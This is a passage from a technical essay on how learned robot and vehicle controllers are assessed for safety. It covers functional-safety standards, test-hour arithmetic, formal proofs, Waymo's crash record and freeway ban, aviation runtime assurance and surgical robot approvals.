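| IEC 61508 | Functional safety in general | Second edition, 2010; third in preparation in 2025 |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | New editions, 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functional safety | Technical report, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI in functional safety | In preparation in 2025 |
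| ISO 13482 | Service robots | New edition in final approval in September 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively, including two-legged ones | Unpublished in September 2026, no date announced |

The last two entries come from Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide for buyers of humanoid robots. The guide examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. The same humanoid may come under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot. These machines need their own rules mainly because a two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut.

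An international standard gives a presumption of conformity with the new EU Machinery Regulation only after the European Commission lists it for that purpose. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first list, and a review of about 670 existing machinery standards was nearly complete. Where an old standard did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI, the Commission planned to carry it over with restrictions. A manufacturer could then rely on an old standard for a robot's emergency-stop circuit but not for the neural network that triggers the stop. The review left out technical reports, so following TR 5469 brings no presumption of conformity. In August, EUROGIP noted that no harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation yet addressed AI.

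### Three million hours without a failure

Although the hourly limits were written for hardware, they show how much testing it would take to demonstrate the same reliability for a learned safety function. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a team needs a failure-free test so long that a system with exactly this rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing it:

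e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0/λ

For λ = 10⁻⁶, T is about 3 million hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years.

| Performance level | Corresponding SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, without a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| c | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
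| e | 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |

A large fleet can collect these hours faster. A thousand robots running around the clock would reach the figure for level d in 125 days. But a single dangerous failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and retraining the network restarts the count unless the team can show that the new version is no worse. The hours must also be relevant. Hours that a person detector spends watching an empty warehouse do not test whether it misses people.

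Counting encounters is more natural for such a detector. If people step into the robot's path ten times an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour allows one miss in 10 million encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 million encounters without a miss.

### From error rates per run to rates per hour

The guarantees in conformal studies typically bound the failure rate at 1 to 10% of runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds, a robot working without pause completes 120 runs an hour. An error rate of 1% then permits 1.2 failures per hour, which is 1.2 million times the limit for level d. Meeting that limit requires an error rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ per run. Because the minimum calibration set grows as one over the error rate, calibration would need about 120 million runs, or a million hours. This is a third of the figure in the table because an ordinary conformal guarantee holds only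 on average over calibration sets.

Multiplying by 120 gives the expected number of failures only under some further assumptions:

- Every run in use resembles the calibration runs. In tests, somebody usually resets the scene, but in use each run starts where the last one ended, perhaps with a cup lying on its side.
- The conditions stay the same for the whole period. Tyres wear, lenses get dirty and people learn to walk closer to the robot.
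- The failure that the team counted is the one that matters for safety. A conformal "failure" is often just an error above a threshold.

The last assumption can make the estimate far too pessimistic. In Binny and Dixit's simulations, most missed positions did not lead to a collision. A manufacturer could therefore estimate the probability of the whole chain of events leading to an injury. If the network errs in 1% of runs and a person is within reach in 1% of runs, and the two are independent, a dangerous error occurs in one run in 10,000. That is still 0.012 dangerous errors per hour, or 12,000 times the limit.

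A second protective measure would have to fail in no more than one of every 12,000 such cases, and its failures would have to be independent of the network's. Two cameras in the same dark corridor do not fail independently. A camera and a laser scanner may, although a glass door can defeat both. The second measure would then provide most of the reduction in risk.

### Why a proof fits better, and what it still needs

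A worst-case proof contains no failure rate. If the robot meets its assumptions, the controller never leaves the safe set, whether it runs for an hour or for 342 years. This suits a target of 10⁻⁶ much better than a bound of 1% per run. But the proof stops applying whenever an assumption fails, so the assessor has to ask how often that happens:

rate of unsafe events ≤ rate of hardware failures + rate of disturbances outside the assumed range + rate of sensor errors outside the assumed range

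This bound is pessimistic because it treats every broken assumption as unsafe. It holds only if the proof covers everything else that could go wrong and the software and hardware match the model.

The robot approaching a person shows how demanding the middle term is. Its proof allows disturbances of up to 2 centimetres per step. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, that limit is five standard deviations from the mean. But the robot takes ten steps a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a disturbance towards the person still exceeds the limit about once every 100 hours.

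For slips to exceed the range only once in a million hours, the range has to grow to about 6.6 standard deviations, or 2.6 centimetres. The guaranteed minimum gap of 1 − 20w metres then falls to 0.48 metres, and the proof fails. One slightly larger slip would hardly ever bring this robot too close, because the worst case requires hundreds of them in the same direction. A proof that also limited how many large disturbances can occur in a row might succeed. Either way, somebody has to justify a probability of one in 36 billion steps, which no feasible test can measure directly. The normal distribution is also an assumption, and is least reliable in the far tail.

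Camera errors are far more frequent. In the taxiing example of Lin and colleagues, a camera taking ten images per second would exceed the proof's error limits about twice a minute. Proofs are therefore most useful for hourly targets when their inputs come from sensors with known failure rates, such as safety-rated laser scanners and wheel encoders.

### Is a missing guarantee what blocks approval?

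The law does not generally require formal guarantees before a learned robot can be approved, though researchers often motivate this work by saying that it does. A manufacturer can put a robot with an unverified VLA on the EU market after its own conformity assessment if a conventional safety function controls the hazards. For a learned safety function, the Machinery Regulation requires assessment by a notified body but does not specify what evidence the body may accept.

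Assessors have no harmonised standard for learned safety functions, no agreed chapter in the Commission's guide and no accepted way to turn a network's test results into a performance level. A formal guarantee alone would not solve this, because assessors would also need rules for judging the model, the disturbance range and the verification software. Each notified body therefore has to decide for itself what evidence is enough, although the lack of a method does not legally ban learned safety functions.

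Manufacturers have good reason to keep the network out of the safety function, because doing so avoids outside assessment, the dispute about self-evolving behaviour and the risk that retraining will require a new certificate. IBF Solutions reports that four European associations, for makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment, asked to postpone the two machine-learning categories. The amending law of July 2026 changed neither the categories nor their starting date.

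This design choice reduces performance. A scanner that stops the robot whenever someone comes near cannot distinguish a person walking past from one reaching for the gripper, so the robot stops more often than necessary. That may be acceptable in a warehouse aisle.

Conventional limits on force and speed are not enough for a robot that lifts patients or hands people hot drinks, because its task requires contact or closeness. These limits can make a collision mild, but they do not prevent the robot from pouring coffee over somebody's hand. The manufacturer has to restrict the robot's tasks, find a simple physical safeguard such as a lid, or ask a notified body to accept a learned safety function. The lack of a safety guarantee and the lack of standards are both obstacles to that last option.

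## How learned controllers are approved without a formal proof

Driverless taxis with learned software carry paying passengers in several US cities, and no regulator required a formal proof about their networks first. Other industries also rely on evidence other than formal proof, such as braking calculations and clinical trials. How well this evidence covers rare failures depends largely on whether a simpler system can take over from the network.

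### A conventional safety layer

In a factory or warehouse, engineers can add conventional safety equipment to a robot that runs an unverified policy. A laser scanner measures the distance to people, and a safety controller compares it with a limit. If the distance is too short, the brakes stop the robot, and the policy cannot override them.

The limit comes from a worst-case calculation. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share space with people, contains a formula that simplifies to

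S = v_h(T_r + T_b) + v_r T_r + B + C

- S is the distance at which the robot must start to stop.
- v_h is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second.
- T_r is the reaction time of the scanner and controller, and T_b is the braking time.
- v_r is the robot's speed, and B is its braking distance.
- C is a margin, here the half-metre limit from the example of the robot approaching a person.

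Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared when its wheels slip. Then S = 1.92 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.12 metres. At 0.3 metres per second, S falls to 1.4 metres.

If the person stands still, the example's policy would never trigger this stop while closing from 2.4 metres to its target gap of 1 metre, because it slows down as it gets closer. If the person walks towards the robot, the stop triggers and the robot is stationary before the gap reaches half a metre. The layer can cover a walking person, which the reachability proof could not, because it has a brake to fall back on and because a stationary robot counts as safe, even if the person then walks into it.

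The calculation is a small reachability analysis that engineers can do by hand. It holds for any policy because it allows for any command up to the speed limit. FEARL and the other designs that put a small checked component around a large model use the same idea.

When a task involves contact, engineers limit force instead of distance. The specification gives a limit for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons for a hand caught against a surface. The table shows which hazards such protections cover. The last hazard comes from Kim and colleagues' paper on modular safeguards.

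| Hazard | Conventional protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives into someone | Scanner and protective stop | Limbs above or below the scanner's plane |
| The arm squeezes a hand | Force limit | A knife or hot pan in the gripper |
| The robot leaves its work area | Position limit | Harm inside the area |
| The robot puts a soft toy on a hot stove | None | The whole hazard |

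The layer works best for a robot that is safe without power. A wheeled robot can have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails, so a broken computer or a cut cable also stops it. A two-legged robot needs its balance sensors, computer and motors to stay upright, so all of them become part of the safety function. A failure in any of them can cause a fall.

A fall also releases much more energy than a slow collision. A 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 620 joules when it falls, compared with 35 joules for a wheeled robot of the same mass moving at 1 metre per second. If the humanoid is 1.7 metres tall and can fall in any direction, the distance of 3.12 metres increases to about 4.8 metres. That distance may be practical in a fenced factory cell but rules out most work in a home.

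### Waymo's record on city streets

A car on a public road cannot stop whenever somebody comes within 3 metres, so this kind of protective stop is of little use there. California instead requires companies to test their vehicles in stages. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles. Each stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy ones.

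These distances are too short to measure how often a car injures people. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.21 with a serious injury or death. A car with ten times these crash rates would have a 15% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a 90% chance of driving that far without a serious one. Evidence about serious crashes can therefore accumulate only after deployment.

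Waymo has the longest such record, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate counts, some calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
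| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter. With 95% confidence, the expected number for this distance is below about nine, and even nine would be 85% fewer than expected for human drivers. The record is weaker evidence about deaths. If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, a car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower, and Waymo has not yet driven that far.

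An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found a similar advantage over about 50 million driverless miles from before 2025. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. The second reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample.

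These figures reflect both the cars and the remote staff who can help when a car runs into difficulty. They also combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. A new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before the company could show, from those miles alone, that it causes fewer such crashes than human drivers. If the company changes the software before then, it has to argue that the miles driven by the old version are still evidence of the new one's safety.

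### The freeway ban

Waymo began taking passengers onto California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused all its freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company's June recall report to the federal government described more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

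On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars still operate on city streets.

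The 82% figure has almost no bearing on these incidents, so the ban does not contradict it. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so it cannot show whether the cars are safer there. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, so it would not have been counted even on a city street.

A good average can hide a danger here, as it can with conformal guarantees. Suppose a car has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary roads, but twenty times as many in one situation that makes up one mile in a thousand. The company could truthfully report an overall reduction of 80%, even though a road worker in that situation would face twenty times the risk posed by human drivers.

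The closures may have been unforeseen when the freeway service began, but they no longer were by November, because Waymo had documented the problem in June and tried to fix it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV based its order on "recurring incursions" despite corrective action. Knowing about the hazard was not enough to prevent these incursions, because the cars still had to recognise each new closure from its cones, signs and parked trucks.

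The incident on Route 101 also shows why miles from a fleet are weaker evidence than the same number of miles from independent drivers. Three human drivers who enter the same closure have made separate mistakes, but three cars with the same software may have repeated one mistake, which other cars in the fleet could also make until somebody changes the software. Confidence intervals that treat crashes as independent do not account for this repetition.

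### Who bears the risk while the record grows

If regulators approve cars on their operating record, the cars have to build that record on roads they share with other people. Passengers choose to take part, but pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and road workers do not. Waymo's cars probably spared these groups many injuries on city streets, but nobody could be sure of that in advance, and the next company's cars may be worse.

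The public cannot check the crash rates of most of those other companies. US companies have to report crashes but not the miles their vehicles drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Cruise, a former competitor, had 50 crashes in the study of the kind a human driver would report to the police, but outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate without its mileage. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) cites the incident as an example of how quickly one failure can derail a business.

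Regulators can reduce the risk by reacting to near misses. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways before any of its cars had hit a road worker. The ban remains until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has not asked for a formal proof or set a maximum failure rate. Waymo could provide evidence by testing its cars on closures not used in training and using the results to bound how often they fail to recognise one.

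Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument that combines test results with an explanation of why they are sufficient. After release, Waymo uses the crash record to check the argument. A formal proof could be part of a safety case, but so could simulations, tests on closed tracks and a review of how the company handles incidents.

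### Aviation: evidence for the network and a simple backup

A failure that could destroy a large aircraft must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, so aviation authorities judge software mainly by how a company developed and tested it. Since 2011, a supplement to the main standard for airborne software has allowed formal analysis to replace some tests, so regulators already accept proofs about conventional code.

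Neural networks fit this process as badly as they fit the functional safety standards for machinery. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", which requires evidence about the training data, the conditions of use and the network's behaviour on new inputs. Its 2024 guidance covered systems that assist a crew or work alongside it, and left more autonomous systems for later. EASA proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), by September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

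The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also chosen a gradual approach. Its 2024 roadmap proposes starting with low-risk uses. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The EU's machinery law does not make this distinction clearly. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews that would cover certification routes and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

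EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied in 2023 how formal methods could contribute to learning assurance. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from measurements of its condition. They examined properties such as these:

- A small change in the measurements produces only a small change in the estimate.
- When the signs of wear increase, the estimated life does not rise.

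A verifier can check both properties over a whole range of inputs, but a network that always predicts 100 hours would also satisfy them, so evidence that the estimates are accurate still has to come from data on real bearings. The network gives maintenance advice and does not control the aircraft, so the proof needs no model of how the aircraft moves. The study therefore supports using formal methods as part of the evidence for a network, but it is not a precedent for certifying a neural flight controller.

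For a network that controls an aircraft, the most practical route is runtime assurance, which the standards organisation ASTM International describes in its practice F3269. A monitor watches the network and switches to a simple backup before the aircraft reaches a dangerous state. Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the backup to the required level of assurance, so the network itself needs less evidence. The authority still has to accept the design for the particular aircraft.

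The monitor has to calculate how far the aircraft will move sideways before it stops. Lin and colleagues' taxiing aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Suppose the monitor and brakes take half a second to react, and the aircraft then slows at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 metres before stopping. If it is heading away from the centreline at 30 degrees, 4.4 of those metres are sideways, so the monitor must trigger the brakes by the time the aircraft is 5.6 metres from the centreline.

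The monitor also needs its own measurement of position, for example from satellite navigation. If it relied on the same camera network as the controller, one wrong estimate could cause errors in both.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, but it often has room for a simple manoeuvre. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters, for example, have a system that predicts collisions with the ground and, if the pilot does not react in time, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The system works regardless of why the pilot failed to react, just as a runtime monitor works without an explanation of the network's behaviour. A humanoid robot in a kitchen has no equally simple manoeuvre, because where it can safely step depends on the people and furniture around it.

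### Surgical robots: a plan that the surgeon approves

Surgical robots usually rely on a person as the backup. A 2024 review by Lee, Baker and colleagues found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared from 2015 to 2023. It rated their autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5:

- 86% were at level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon who remains in control.
- 6%, or three robots, reached level 3, the highest level found, where the robot can carry out a plan once the surgeon has approved it.
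- The FDA listed only two of the 49 as using machine learning.

Most of these robots reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo procedure instead. Manufacturers submit results from engineering tests and, for some devices, clinical trials, but neither procedure generally requires a mathematical proof.

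AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a water jet, went through the De Novo procedure in 2017. The surgeon outlines the target tissue on an ultrasound image, and the robot follows the outline. Of the 181 men in the main trial, 116 had the robotic treatment.

A trial of this size can compare common complications, but it provides little information about rare ones. A complication that affects one patient in a thousand has an 89% chance of not occurring in any of the 116 patients. This uncertainty is more acceptable for a robot that follows an approved outline than for a learned policy that chooses each cut, because the surgeon can see the plan before the robot starts and can stop the robot at any time.

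In research, learned policies have performed surgery more independently. In 2025, a group led by Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders outside the animals' bodies without a failure. Eight successes show only that the failure rate is below about 31%, with 95% confidence. Live patients bleed and breathe, and their anatomy varies, so trials of such a robot would also have to cover complications that these tests could not produce.

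### Is formal proof necessary?

The case for formal methods is strongest for failures that are rare, severe and hard to test. Kim and colleagues argue in their paper on modular safeguards that the worst physical failures seldom appear in training data, and that statistical learning is poorly suited to limits a robot must never exceed. They conclude that a robot still needs explicit low-level enforcement outside the large model. Operating records support this view, because even 271 million miles are too few for a firm conclusion about deaths, and most robot makers will never have a comparable record.

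Enforcement requires a worst-case bound on the robot's behaviour, but for a robot with good brakes, the safety layer alone can provide that bound, without a proof about the network.

The opposing view is that researchers are working on the wrong problem. Kim and colleagues themselves write that limits on collisions, joints and forces are relatively well understood and that existing control methods largely handle them. Others go further and call physical safety solved, while almost nothing checks whether an action is sensible in its context. The closures on Route 101 fit this view, because the cars hit nothing but drove where a human driver would have known not to go. A proof would have helped only after the software had recognised the hazard, as with the cup near the table edge.

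Even a correct physical limit can lead to the wrong action. Chest compressions can break ribs but are still the right treatment for cardiac arrest, while the same force on a healthy person would be an assault. A robot with a fixed force limit could not give effective compressions, and without the limit it would have to detect reliably whether the patient's heart had stopped. Reachability analysis can bound the force in both cases, but it cannot determine whether the heart has stopped.

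Physical safety is only partly solved. Conventional limits work well for slow robots that can stop and do not need to touch anyone, but much less well for robots that have to balance. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that physical safety filters depend on predefined unsafe states and accurate models, which robots in unstructured surroundings often lack.

A robot that lifts a patient out of bed cannot simply let go or switch off if something goes wrong. A proof that the arms can hold and lower the patient safely, whatever the policy commands, would cover a failure too dangerous to provoke in tests with patients. The robot would still have to recognise a cry of pain and stop lifting.
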